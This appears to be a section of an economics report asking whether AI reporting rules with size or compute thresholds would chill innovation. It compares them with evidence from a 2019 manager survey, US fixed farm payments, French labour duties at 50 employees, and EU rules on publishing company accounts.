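In the models, companies calculate their best response. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues' *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022) instead reports an August 2019 survey experiment with 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and wholesale, and transport. The same four researchers describe the experiment in detail in an earlier working paper, Lee, Larsen and colleagues' *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (2019).

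All the managers read a short introduction about companies that had adopted AI early. A control group then read a paragraph about AI strategy that mentioned bias, safety and privacy but no law. The other four groups, each about a fifth of the sample, read about one of the following:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, which they were told would make firms disclose how they built and used AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency;
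- the plans of the federal agency that regulates their industry;
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights;
- California's new privacy law.

The first of these is close to a capability-neutral reporting rule. Managers who read about it planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes over the following year, a drop of about 16 per cent from the average of 3.4. Reading about existing law reduced the number slightly more. Reading about the privacy law had a clear effect only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the managers and their firms, and the effect of reading about the agencies' plans was small enough to be due to chance.

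The total AI budget did not change significantly in the full sample, but managers who read about the bill gave 3 percentage points more of it to developing an AI strategy, which received about 15 per cent on average. They took most of this from staff training and from AI packages sold by outside companies. All four kinds of information made managers attach more importance to safety and accidents. None significantly changed plans for joint research, patents or new AI products in the full sample, although managers in health care planned more patents and those in retail planned fewer.

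The 16 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what a disclosure law would do. The paragraph on existing law described no new duty, yet it discouraged managers at least as much as the paragraph on the bill did. Managers may have been reacting more to possible legal trouble, which belongs to the risk channel, than to the work of writing a report. The fall in planned adoption was also concentrated in firms with annual revenue below $10 million. The bill would probably have exempted many of these firms, because it covered firms with revenue of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers.

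Some of the survey's results may also be due to chance. The survey measured more than 20 outcomes for each of four groups. With over 80 comparisons, about four would look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the information had no effect. The rise in concern about safety is more convincing than most of the results because it appeared in all four groups. The differences between industries deserve less weight because each comes from a smaller part of the sample.

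These managers also worked for customers of AI developers, the downstream firms in Tsoy's terms, and not for developers themselves. If such firms buy less AI, developers earn less from research, but the survey did not measure how developers would respond. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, makes this distinction and suggests that regulation could slow innovation among companies that use AI while encouraging it among those that produce it. It also notes that the findings concern intentions, not behaviour. A manager loses nothing by giving a cautious answer in an online survey, which took seven minutes on average, and might still buy the software once a competitor had it.

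Later work confirms that such intentions are easy to move. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. About three-quarters of the managers said their teams already used AI at least weekly, but a video about AI replacing workers still lowered willingness to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. A video about productivity made no significant difference on average. The researchers did not test information about regulation, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 experiment using the AI laws now in force.

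## Fixed payments to farmers that were meant not to affect production

Unlike the managers in the 2019 survey, American farmers have lived under a formally neutral policy for years, and economists have measured what they planted. Between 1996 and 2002, the US government paid them about $36 billion under contracts that did not require them to grow anything. An AI reporting rule imposes a cost instead of providing a payment, but both raise the question of whether a sum that does not depend on output can still change it.

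### How the payments worked

Until 1995, the government supported farmers through target prices, and paid them when market prices fell short. The Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act of 1996 replaced this system with seven years of fixed payments. Hoffman, in *Agricultural Market Transition Act*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), gives the formula for each crop on a farm:

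payment = 0.85 × contract acres × payment yield × national rate.

The contract acres and the payment yield came from the farm's records before the Act. A farm with 400 contract acres of corn and a payment yield of 100 bushels an acre therefore received money for 34,000 bushels every year, whatever it grew. At 28 cents a bushel, the corn rate under the 2002 farm law, the payment came to $9,520.

Congress also fixed the national total in advance, at $5.57 billion for 1996, $5.8 billion for 1998 and about $4 billion for 2002. Farmers could plant almost any crop or leave the land idle. They had to follow conservation rules and keep the land in agricultural use, and most could not grow fruit or vegetables on it. The rule on fruit and vegetables looked minor in 1996, but the United States later lost part of a trade dispute because of it.

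The design followed new international trade rules. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had agreed to limit farm subsidies but exempted a "green box" of policies that distort trade little or not at all. *How coupled are decoupled farm payments?* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2007) explains that the WTO criteria concern a payment's design. Its amount may not depend on what a farmer produces, on prices or on the land and other inputs used after a fixed base period. The OECD instead considers a payment's effect, and counts it as fully decoupled only if it does not influence production decisions.

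### Why theory predicts no effect

The farmer receives the $9,520 whether they plant 400 acres or none, so the payment, like the flat registration fee in the worked example, should not affect how much they plant. But a subsidy of 28 cents per bushel harvested would add $28 to the return on an acre that yields 100 bushels, and some poor land would become worth planting.

Goodwin and Mishra (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Acreage Effects of U.S. Farm Program Payments*, state two conditions for fixed payments not to affect production. Farmers must care only about average profit, not risk, and they must be able to borrow freely. A third condition is that farmers believe what they plant now won't change later payments. Real farmers can depart from all three conditions, and each departure can let a fixed payment affect output.

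### Wealth and the willingness to bear risk

The argument about risk comes from Hennessy (1998), *The Production Effects of Agricultural Income Support Policies under Uncertainty*. It assumes that people become more willing to accept a given gamble as they get richer, which economists call decreasing absolute risk aversion. For example, a millionaire worries less about possibly losing $100 than someone with $2,000 does.

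In simplified notation, the farmer chooses an input a, such as land or fertiliser, before knowing how prices and weather, e, will turn out. The farmer picks the a that maximises the expected value of

U(W + π(a, e) + G).

W is the farmer's initial wealth, π is the profit from the market, G is the government payment and U is the satisfaction the farmer gets from the total. If each extra dollar were equally satisfying, G would add the same satisfaction to every option and would not change the farmer's choice. But if extra dollars matter less to a richer person, G makes a bad harvest easier to bear, and a farmer who had been holding back because of risk uses more of the input.

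Suppose U is the natural logarithm of wealth, a standard example of such preferences. A farmer has $300,000, and each acre of a risky crop earns $150 in a good year and loses $100 in a bad one, with equal chances. The farmer does best by planting one acre for every $600 of wealth, or 500 acres. The table compares two payments that each cost the government $9,000 a year on average and do not depend on what the farmer plants.

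| Payment | Good year | Bad year | Acres planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 500 |
| Fixed | $9,000 | $9,000 | 515 |
| Only in bad years | $0 | $18,000 | 590 |

The fixed payment adds 15 acres because it makes the farmer richer. The payment for bad years adds 90, mostly because it works as free insurance. Hennessy separates these wealth and insurance effects. In his simulation of a Midwestern corn farm, support that rose when prices fell increased output by at most 2.75 per cent and nitrogen use by at most 15 per cent. The insurance effect was much larger than the wealth effect. He concluded that a payment meant to be neutral should not vary with the source of the uncertainty.

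The logarithm exaggerates the wealth effect because it makes acreage grow in proportion to wealth. *Decoupled Payments and Farmers’ Production Decisions Under Risk*, by Makki, Somwaru and Vandeveer, describes a more realistic calculation that Young and Westcott published in 2000. They used earlier estimates that a 1 per cent rise in wealth increases acreage by only 0.09 to 0.27 per cent, and calculated that the fixed payments added 180,000 to 570,000 acres a year to a total of about 180 million, or 0.3 per cent at most.

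### Credit, labour, land and expectations

A farmer who has a profitable field but can't borrow enough to plant it will put a fixed payment into production, just as the developer with a limited budget took the registration fee out of research spending. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Decoupled Payments* (2003) simulated an extreme case in which farmers invested every dollar of the payments in agriculture. Even then, national farm output rose by no more than 0.1 per cent in the long run. In practice, many households saved the money, spent it or invested it outside farming.

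The payments could raise or lower the hours farmers work on the farm, because a richer household may take more leisure or may give up a job in town to farm full-time. Bhaskar and Beghin review three studies, which report small and mixed effects. In one, doubling the payments would have raised farmers' hours on the farm by about 1.7 per cent, while another found no significant change in those hours and a tiny increase in leisure.

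The payments had a large effect on land prices. The right to a payment went with the land, so buyers and tenants bid more for land that carried it. The USDA report estimated that the payments raised land values by about 8 per cent and that the farmers working the land may have kept as little as 40 per cent of the money, with the rest going to landowners through higher rents. Two studies in Bhaskar and Beghin's review found that an extra dollar of annual payment raised the price of an acre by $4 to $5. That is roughly the value of five years of payments at an interest rate of 5 per cent, so buyers seem to have treated the programme as temporary. Higher land prices can keep farmland from being turned into housing, and they give owners more collateral to borrow against, but they don't increase crop yields.

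The remaining channel, expectations, would operate even if farmers were indifferent to risk and had all the credit they wanted. Payments depended on past acreage, so for farmers who thought their acreage records might later be updated, the fixed payment was partly a subsidy for each acre they planted now. Congress did let farmers update these records in 2002. *So Many Articles and So Few Comparisons* (Gerlt, Thompson and Dewbre, 2019) uses figures for an Iowa farm where each eligible acre of corn brought a payment of about $38 a year. A farmer who saw a 50 per cent chance of another update could expect each additional acre planted in the years that would count to bring an extra $19 a year for as long as the new programme lasted.

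In a later model by Bhaskar and Beghin, such a farmer with 825 acres would plant about 20 more, an increase of 2.4 per cent. Real farmers may have been less likely to act on such calculations. In a survey of farmers in Iowa and Mississippi, respondents on average put the chance of an update at 40 per cent, but only 17 per cent said they would change their planting or use of inputs because of it. In a laboratory experiment, participants divided tokens between a supported crop and another one. Payments linked to prices moved 5.4 per cent of the tokens towards the supported crop, rising to 7.9 per cent when participants also faced a possible update.

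Some economists argue that fixed payments also keep weak farms in business by covering their fixed costs. Chau and de Gorter estimated that abolishing the payments would have cut US wheat output by about 3.4 per cent because some farms would have closed. That figure is probably too high, because neighbours could have rented or bought the land of farms that closed, and an owner who stopped planting would still have received the payment.

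### What farmers planted

Goodwin and Mishra estimated the combined effect in *Are “Decoupled” Farm Program Payments Really Decoupled?* (2004), using survey data on 4,121 commercial farms in the Corn Belt, the main US growing region, from 1998 to 2001. They compared each farm's acreage with its fixed payments, allowing for prices, wealth, debt and insurance. A 1 per cent rise in payments was associated with an increase in acreage of about 0.03 per cent for corn, 0.02 per cent for soybeans and 0.04 per cent for wheat.

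The average farm in the sample grew 373 acres of corn. With an elasticity of 0.03, a 10 per cent higher payment would add 0.3 per cent, or about one acre, and doubling the payment would add about 11 acres. If soybeans and wheat are included, doubling the payment would add about 20 acres to a farm with 800.

These elasticities are small partly because the payments were small. The payments averaged $13.74 an acre, while an acre of corn brought in about $370, so doubling them would have raised the income from that acre by less than 4 per cent. A 3 per cent increase in planting is a strong response to so little money. Gerlt and colleagues calculate that, per dollar, the fixed payments were associated with more than four times as much extra cropland as market revenue was. This is hard to believe, since planting more directly increases market revenue but not the fixed payment. The true elasticities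 are probably lower than Goodwin and Mishra's estimates.

Goodwin and Mishra pointed out one likely reason themselves. Land that suited corn in the early 1990s later earned its owner large payments and still suited corn, so payments and acreage would rise together even if neither influenced the other. But their results were similar when they used county data and controlled for earlier acreage. Weber and Key (2011), in *How Much Do Decoupled Payments Affect Production?*, identified a second problem. A farmer who rents an enrolled field gains its acres and its payments at the same time, which can look like an effect of the payments in a statistical comparison.

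Farmers' response to the emergency "market loss" payments, which Congress voted from 1998 when crop prices were low, fits Hennessy's argument. These payments did not require planting either, but farmers had learned to expect them in bad years. The elasticity of corn acreage was about 0.10, three times that for the fixed payments, so doubling the emergency payments would have added about 37 acres of corn to the average farm. A natural explanation is that the payments acted as insurance, although Goodwin and Mishra found no significant response for soybeans or wheat and could not tell from their data why the payments affected planting. They found no clear sign that wealth or debt changed how farmers responded to the fixed payments.

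Estimates from Kansas are lower still. *Decoupling farm policies*, a 2005 study by Serra and colleagues, put the elasticity of output at 0.006. A later study by some of the same economists put it at 0.00043, which means that doubling the payments would raise output by about 0.04 per cent. Both studies modelled how payments change attitudes to risk, so they provide little evidence about credit or land. However, *Three Essays on the Production Effects of Decoupled Payments*, Girante's 2008 doctoral thesis, followed Kansas farms over time and found significant effects on acreage. In its simulations, payments gave wheat farmers more collateral to borrow against, which let them plant more.

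The largest estimates come from O'Donoghue and Whitaker, who compared groups of similar farms before and after the 2002 law. Payments to the average farm rose by about 40 per cent and its acreage by 9 to 16 per cent, which implies an elasticity between 0.23 and 0.40. This is roughly ten times what Goodwin and Mishra found.

Weber and Key studied 6,634 ZIP codes instead of individual farms. These areas produced 81 per cent of the national output of the supported crops. The 2002 law extended fixed payments to soybeans and other oilseeds based on past harvests, so areas that had grown a lot of them received a larger increase for reasons unrelated to what farmers planted in 2007. In a simple comparison, areas where payments grew by an extra 1 per cent produced about 0.2 per cent more. But when Weber and Key used only the part of the increase explained by past oilseed harvests, they found no detectable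 effect on national output or the area harvested. Some versions of the analysis still showed an increase for the Midwest alone.

Payments can make individual farms expand substantially without increasing the total land farmed in the country, because a farm that receives more money can take over its neighbour's land. The farms O'Donoghue and Whitaker studied may well have grown this way. If so, the payments changed who farmed the land but not how much was farmed, much as a registration fee in the worked example closed the small developer but hardly reduced total research. A study of AI developers that followed only the companies still in business could similarly mistake a shift of research between companies for a change in the total.

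European evidence mostly concerns payments per hectare of particular crops, which are only partly decoupled. Sckokai and Moro, using Italian farm accounts, estimated acreage elasticities from 0.005 for oilseeds to 0.088 for some cereals. Frandsen, Gersfelt and Jensen simulated a switch from all existing EU farm support to a single fixed payment on land. In their simulation, wheat output fell by 6.9 per cent and cattle output by 11 per cent, while land prices rose by 75 per cent. These are projections, and in another European simulation the fall in wheat output ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 per cent, depending on how the earlier payments were modelled. The projections still suggest that the old subsidies affected production far more than a fixed payment would.

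Bhaskar and Beghin concluded from the literature as a whole that fixed payments affect farmers' decisions through many channels, but that the measured effects are small, except on land values. They left open whether several small effects might add up to a large one. Weber and Key's later result makes a large combined effect on national output unlikely, since their method would have picked up all the channels together.

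### The cotton dispute

Brazil began a WTO case against American cotton subsidies in September 2002. The United States argued that its fixed payments were decoupled from production because farmers did not have to grow cotton, or anything else, to receive them. The WTO panel rejected this argument in 2004 because farmers who grew fruit or vegetables on contract land could lose some of the payment, so the amount depended on what they grew.

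According to *Brazil/Cotton WTO Dispute* (2005), a summary of the ruling on appeal, this restriction disqualified both the 1996 payments and their successors from the green box. The panel declined to rule on whether letting farmers update their acreage also broke the rules, although that had worried economists much more. The United States had argued that Brazil could not challenge the 1996 payments because the law behind them had expired. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that a subsidy can still have effects after the law that created it has ended.

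The fixed payments failed a test of design because of one condition. The ruling does not mean that they caused farmers to grow more cotton, and most studies found that they had little effect on output. The finding that American subsidies had significantly depressed cotton prices concerned other programmes, including one that paid farmers more when prices fell. An AI rule can have the same weakness in its design. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption, for example, makes a developer's duties depend on which licence it chooses.

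### From farm households to AI developers

Unlike a farm payment, a compliance duty takes money away. In the example with the logarithm, this reverses the result, and a fixed cost of $9,000 reduces planting from 500 acres to 485. For a business close to failure, the effects are not symmetric, because a fee can close any firm whose profit it exceeds, while a payment cannot make a profitable farm close. Evidence that payments had little effect is therefore less reassuring for small developers than for large ones.

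A farm family often has much of its wealth in one business and decides for itself how much risk to take. Shareholders in a large AI company can spread their money over many firms, so a compliance bill of a few million dollars should hardly change how much risk they want the company to take. This wealth effect is already small for farmers and should be close to zero for these shareholders, though it could be larger for a start-up whose founders have put all their wealth into it. The choice between work and leisure, which matters on a family farm, has no close equivalent in a company that hires its researchers.

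Farm payments also provide little evidence about the compliance and information channels, because receiving one takes almost no staff time, doesn't delay the harvest and reveals nothing useful to neighbouring farmers.

Hennessy's distinction between wealth and insurance applies better to AI, at least for firms whose owners dislike risk. In the same example, a cost of $18,000 that falls only in bad years reduces planting to 410 acres, even though it averages the same $9,000. An AI duty that costs little in normal times but leads to an expensive investigation after an accident could likewise discourage a cautious developer more than a steady fee with the same average cost.

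Expectations about future rules may matter even to a company that is rich and indifferent to risk. If developers believe that a future licensing system will favour those already on a register, they have a reason to register early, and perhaps to train a model large enough to qualify. Lawmakers could remove that reason by ruling out any such advantage in advance, but only if developers believed them. Congress updated the acreage on which American farmers' payments were based, even though a law had fixed those payments for seven years.

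## The French rules that begin at 50 employees

French labour law is a well-studied example of a size threshold. For many years, a firm that reached 50 employees took on duties towards its staff, none of which concerned research or new products. Economists have found signs that these duties made firms just below the threshold innovate less, although some of the evidence depends on employee numbers the firms reported themselves.

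At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a works council, an elected staff body with a budget from the employer. It also had to create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. To make nine or more people redundant at once, it needed a complex plan supervised by the labour ministry. The *Online Appendix* to the main study of these rules lists other duties that began at 10, 11, 20, 25 and 200 employees, but the heaviest duties began at 50.

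In 2000, France had about three times as many firms with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55. If the number of firms were inversely proportional to the square of their size, a common pattern elsewhere, the ratio would be about 1.5. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses this bunching to estimate the cost of the duties, but does not examine whether firms also did less research. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines that question.

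### Why the duties act like a tax on innovation

In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm is a collection of product lines, each earning the same profit and needing the same number of workers. Research gives the firm a chance to take over another line from a rival. If it succeeds, it gains workers as well as profit, which can take it over the threshold. The duties are modeled as a tax on all the profit of any firm that has reached the threshold.

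Suppose each line earns 100, the threshold is 14 lines and the tax is 2.59 per cent, which are close to the study's values for France. A firm with 5 lines gains 100 by adding another. A firm with 13 lines also earns another 100, but it then owes about 36 in tax on its full profit of 1,400, so it gains only about 64. A firm with 20 lines already pays the tax, so it gains about 97.

The effect on innovation depends on how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. In the model, a rate of innovation z costs an amount proportional to z^1.5. A firm innovates until the cost of a little more innovation, which rises with √z, equals the gain, so its rate of innovation is proportional to the square of the gain. Just below the threshold, the gain is 0.64 of its normal level, so innovation per line falls to 0.64², or about 41 per cent of its normal rate, compared with about 95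 per cent above the threshold.

In the model, owners look only one step ahead. When the economists let them plan further, firms began to hold back earlier, which made the dip below the threshold wider and shallower, but the total loss of innovation hardly changed.

### Patents below the threshold

The study used tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 French firms, which had between 10 and 100 employees when they first appeared in the data. Only 4,084 filed a patent in that period. The share of firms with at least one patent rose almost in a straight line with size, fell sharply just below 50 employees and then rose more slowly among larger firms. The model predicts this pattern, but firms with 47 employees may also differ from firms with 40 in ways unrelated to the law.

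In a stronger test, the economists examined what firms did when demand for their products grew. For 20,640 exporting manufacturers, they measured how much each foreign country's imports of each product had changed, excluding those from France. They weighted these changes by what each firm had sold abroad at the start. A firm that already exported cars to China, for example, would benefit from a Chinese car boom it had not caused.

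On average, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents two years later, but the response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees. This is better evidence than the dip alone because it compares how firms reacted to similar opportunities.

The economists also repeated the test for 12 size groups. The drop was largest and clearest at 45 to 49 employees, but the drop at 25 to 29, where the model predicts none, was also statistically significant. With 12 groups, one such result could easily arise by chance, but it still shows that these estimates are noisy.

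### From patents to a profit tax

The duties have no single price, so Aghion and colleagues inferred one from the patents. In their model, innovation rises with size at a slower rate above the threshold, and the ratio of the two slopes depends only on the tax, τ, and the cost of research. They estimated a slope of 1.801 for firms with 10 to 45 employees and 1.709 for firms with 50 to 100. The second is 94.9 per cent of the first, so

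(1 − τ)² = 0.949,

which gives a tax of 2.59 per cent. The square comes from the assumed cost of research. The calculation leaves out firms just below the threshold, where the dip would distort the slopes.

In the economists' model of the French economy, this tax lowered innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to reduce annual growth from about 1.72 to 1.62 per cent. About four-fifths of the loss came from firms of a given size innovating less, and almost none came from the shift towards smaller firms.

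This estimate is very uncertain. When the economists varied the two slopes at random within their margins of error, the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 1 per cent to one of 10.5 per cent. The difference between the slopes is smaller than its standard error, and on those figures there is roughly a one in five chance of a slope ratio that implies no loss. The estimate also depends on the research-cost exponent. The economists took 1.5 from a separate study of firms of similar size, but the loss would be 2.9 per cent with an exponent of 2 and 9.2 per cent with 1.3.

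For exporting manufacturers, the economists could also calculate the tax from the response to demand. This gave 6.1 per cent, close to the 6.4 per cent they got from the slopes for the same firms. The agreement makes it more likely that the rules have some effect on these firms, but these firms patent far more than the average French firm.

The economy-wide figure also depends on the assumption that the cost of the duties grows with profit. A fixed cost would still discourage firms just below the threshold, but it would barely affect larger ones, so most of the estimated loss would disappear. Aghion and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that France has fewer firms than expected at every size above 50, not only at sizes just above it. They also cite earlier work by Garicano and colleagues, which put the fixed part of the cost at less than one worker's wage.

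Finally, the 5.7 per cent loss does not account for any benefits of the rules. A works council or a profit-sharing scheme may be worth having even if it reduces the number of patents.

### Why radical innovation held up

The duties seem to have discouraged small improvements much more than major ones. The economists called a patent radical if later patents cited it more often than 90 per cent of patents from the same field and year. Just below the threshold, the response to demand fell sharply for other patents but not significantly for radical ones. The result was similar when they used software to measure how much a patent's text differed from earlier patents in its field.

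In an extended version of the model, a radical innovation brings a firm four new lines instead of one, so the firm with 13 lines would grow to 17. It would gain 400 without the tax and 356 with it. The tax takes 11 per cent of the reward for a radical innovation, compared with 36 per cent for an incremental one. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) argue in *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that growing from 49 employees to 51 is unlikely to repay the research, so a firm that is going to cross the threshold may as well aim to go far beyond it.

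Radical patents are rare, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect. Allowing for both radical and incremental innovation reduces the estimated national loss only from 5.7 to 5.3 per cent, since most innovation is incremental. Firms near the threshold also kept patenting automation technology, which can raise output without adding staff.

### Declared and actual employees

Most studies of the threshold use the employee counts that firms declare in their tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated those counts from social security records, which list each worker and are harder to manipulate, and found that the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

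Many firms had apparently crossed the threshold without declaring it. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent around the threshold. Carelessness would not explain why firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 exactly two.

Firms risked little by misreporting their headcount, because the number did not usually affect their tax bill and inspectors rarely checked it. Under-reporting could also let them avoid the duties, since unions and employees often had no other figure to rely on. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent at 50 *declared* employees, but hardly changed at 50 actual employees. Firms that declared 49 employees later grew about as much as those that declared 50 or more.

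Aghion and colleagues reply that the social security records also contain errors. Up to 18 per cent of the figures for hours worked are estimates, and the records leave out agency workers, who count towards the legal threshold. They add that their tax calculation compares firms on either side of the threshold and does not need an exact count at 49.

That is a reasonable defence of the tax calculation, but a weaker one of the dip in patenting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that firms that misreported performed worse economically than those that did not. If the misreporting firms also patented less, including them among firms declaring 45 to 49 employees would produce a dip even if no firm had cut its research. Linking patents to the recalculated employee numbers would help show whether this explains the dip.

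Company accounts are also hard to interpret. Firms that declared at least 50 employees made about €5,300 of profit per employee, compared with €6,400 for those that declared 40 to 49. The gap is 17 per cent, far more than a tax of 2.59 per cent. For a firm with 50 employees, it comes to about €55,000, but around €20,000 of that is profit-sharing, which is transferred to staff rather than lost. Some of the rest may exist because firms with stronger financial results were more likely to misreport their headcount.

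### Thresholds in compute and revenue

The duties in AI laws mostly impose fixed costs, unlike the tax in the French model. The table shows how much this difference matters for the same firm. It uses a fixed cost of 36, which deters the firm with 13 lines as strongly as the tax does.

| Growth in product lines | Gain without duties | Gain with a 2.59% tax | Gain with a fixed cost of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
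| From 5 to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| From 13 to 14 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| From 13 to 17 | 400 | 356 | 364 |
| From 20 to 21 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Under a fixed cost, only firms about to cross the threshold lose anything, and those that cross it by a wide margin lose little of their gain. The 5.7 per cent estimate is therefore a poor guide to how AI reporting laws affect total research, which should depend mainly on how many developers are near a threshold and how fast they are growing past it.

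Leading AI developers increase their training compute in much larger steps than a French firm hiring its fiftieth employee. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stay below the American threshold by cutting the run by about a tenth, but one planning 4 × 10^26 would have to cut it by three-quarters.

A developer chooses its training compute in advance, so it can stop exactly where it wants. Revenue, like a French firm's headcount, grows with success and is harder to control. So the revenue threshold in the American state laws could also discourage research if a better model would bring a company just enough sales to cross it, but few AI companies grow slowly enough for this to matter.

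A 2019 law changed the threshold so that a firm counts as having crossed it only after five consecutive calendar years with 50 or more employees, according to Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so-called PACTE Law*. This helps a firm that briefly needs a fiftieth worker, but the same delay would work badly in AI rules. A company that reached $500 million in revenue and then doubled it every year would have $8 billion by the fifth year, before it had to comply.

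The dispute over French employee numbers also affects how to test for bunching in AI. If many developers declared training runs just below a threshold, they might have trained smaller models, or they might have under-reported their compute. Regulators could tell which had happened by checking the declared figures against cloud providers' bills or records of chip use, much as Askenazy and colleagues used social security records.

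## Compulsory publication of company accounts in Europe

European company law requires firms above a certain size to publish their full accounts. These accounts must describe the firm's research, among other things, but the rule neither limits nor rewards research. It adds little paperwork, because smaller firms must prepare the same accounts but may keep most of them private. Any effect on innovation therefore probably comes from rivals, customers and suppliers reading what the firm has published. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, revised 2025) found that fewer firms innovated where more of them had to publish, but found no fall in industries' total innovation spending.

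### What firms have to publish

The EU has regulated company accounts since the 1980s. Its rules cover limited-liability firms, whose owners can lose their investment but do not have to pay the firm's debts. A full set of accounts includes a balance sheet, an income statement, detailed notes and a management report on the firm's strategy, products, risks, investment plans and research.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013), countries may let small firms publish less, leaving out the income statement and the management report. The EU limits how high the thresholds for this exemption can be, but countries may choose lower ones. In 2006 they differed widely:

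| Country | Total assets | Annual sales | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €4,015,000 | €8,030,000 | 50 |
| Italy | €3,125,000 | €6,250,000 | 50 |
| Greece | €1,500,000 | €3,000,000 | 50 |
| France | €267,000 | €534,000 | 10 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Portugal had no exemption. The EU has since raised its standard limits for a small firm to €5 million in assets and €10 million in sales, according to the German accounting standards body DRSC (2023).

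Synergy Health Radeberg, a German health technology firm, lost its exemption in 2013. For 2012 it had published a short balance sheet and brief notes. A year later its accounts also covered sales and profitability in each part of the business, investments, and research-related income.

### Who gains and who loses from published accounts

Most firms protect their innovations through secrecy rather than patents. A firm may keep a profitable niche only while others don't know how profitable it is. Chicago Booth Review's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* (2022) explains that gross margins can also reveal advantages in production and sourcing. A customer who sees a high margin can demand a lower price. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey of private European firms in which 61 per cent worried that competitors would read their published accounts, and 48 per cent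 had downloaded a competitor's.

Losing secrecy can reduce research even if publishing accounts costs nothing. In the earlier worked example, a developer earned 40√x from x units of research and chose x = 400. If rivals who read its accounts took a tenth of those earnings, it would earn 36√x and choose x = 324, or 19 per cent less research. Publication mainly reduces the reward for success, because rivals do not want to enter a market where a firm's accounts show losses.

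Other firms can gain from the same information. A supplier may learn which products are selling well and improve its own, and a competitor may find a market worth entering. Lenders can judge a borrower more easily, which may make research cheaper to finance. The financing benefit is probably small for most private firms, because their banks already see the accounts and a firm that expects to gain from publishing can do so voluntarily.

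### Comparing industries across countries

Breuer and colleagues compared industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. They measured innovation using a confidential EU survey that asks firms whether they have introduced new or significantly improved products or processes. An innovation counts if it is new to the firm, even if competitors already have it. On average, 38 per cent of the firms in an industry innovated by this definition, while only about 6 per cent had applied for a patent.

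The share of an industry's firms that exceed the national thresholds is an unreliable measure of the rule's reach because it partly depends on how well the industry is doing. If a new technology helps Danish machine makers grow, more of them will cross the threshold and more will innovate, so publication might appear to encourage innovation. To avoid this, the researchers pooled firms from all the countries and years into one standard size distribution for each industry, then applied each country's thresholds to it to calculate what share of firms would have to publish. Within an industry, this share differs between countries only because their thresholds differ.

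Suppose that 20 per cent of Europe's machine makers have at least 50 employees and 60 per cent have at least 10. For restaurants, the shares are 2 and 12 per cent. Lowering a threshold from 50 employees to 10 would then require another 40 per cent of machine makers to publish their accounts, but only another 10 per cent of restaurants. If publication discourages innovation, a country with the lower threshold should have a larger shortfall in innovation among machine makers than among restaurants.

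The study's equation has the form

Y = βR + country effect + industry effect + error.

Y is the share of firms that innovate, R is the standardised share that must publish, and β is the effect of publication. The country and industry effects can change every year. They remove influences that affect a whole country, such as national taxes, or an industry throughout Europe, such as new technologies.

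Other national rules with size thresholds could still distort the comparison. In France, some labour-law obligations began at 10 employees, which was also the accounting threshold until 2010. The labour and accounting rules would both most affect industries with many firms just above that size. Some countries also require an audit above the accounting threshold, so part of the measured effect could come from the cost of compliance.

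### Fewer innovators but no fall in total spending

The estimate of β was −0.182, so requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to publish accounts was associated with a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the share that innovate, or about 5 per cent of the average share.

The fall extended beyond trivial changes. The share of firms with products new to their market fell by 6 per cent of its average, and the share with products new to their country by 10 per cent, although these estimates are less precise. Imitation did not fall. The French duties at 50 employees, by contrast, seemed to discourage mostly small improvements. A plausible reason is that a firm can make crossing a headcount threshold worthwhile by growing far beyond it, whereas under compulsory publication a very profitable invention gives competitors more reason to study the firm's accounts.

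Average innovation spending fell by 16 per cent for every additional 10 per cent of firms required to publish, but total spending in the industry did not fall. With a fixed number of firms, an ordinary average could not behave this way, because it would fall in proportion to the total. Breuer and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of firms' spending, which gives a small firm's percentage change as much weight as a large firm's. An invented industry with nine small firms and one large one shows the difference:

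| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each small firm | €100,000 | €50,000 | −50% |
| Large firm | €10,000,000 | €10,450,000 | +4.5% |
| Total | €10,900,000 | €10,900,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary average | €1,090,000 | €1,090,000 | 0 |
| Average of logarithms, converted to euros | €158,000 | €85,000 | −46% |

The logarithmic average is also very sensitive to firms that stop innovating. The researchers added one euro to each firm's spending because zero has no logarithm. If one small firm in this industry stopped spending and nothing else changed, the total would fall by less than 1 per cent but the logarithmic average would fall by 68 per cent. Breuer and colleagues report that their conclusions hold without the extra euro, but the 16 per cent figure is still a poor guide to how much total research spending fell.

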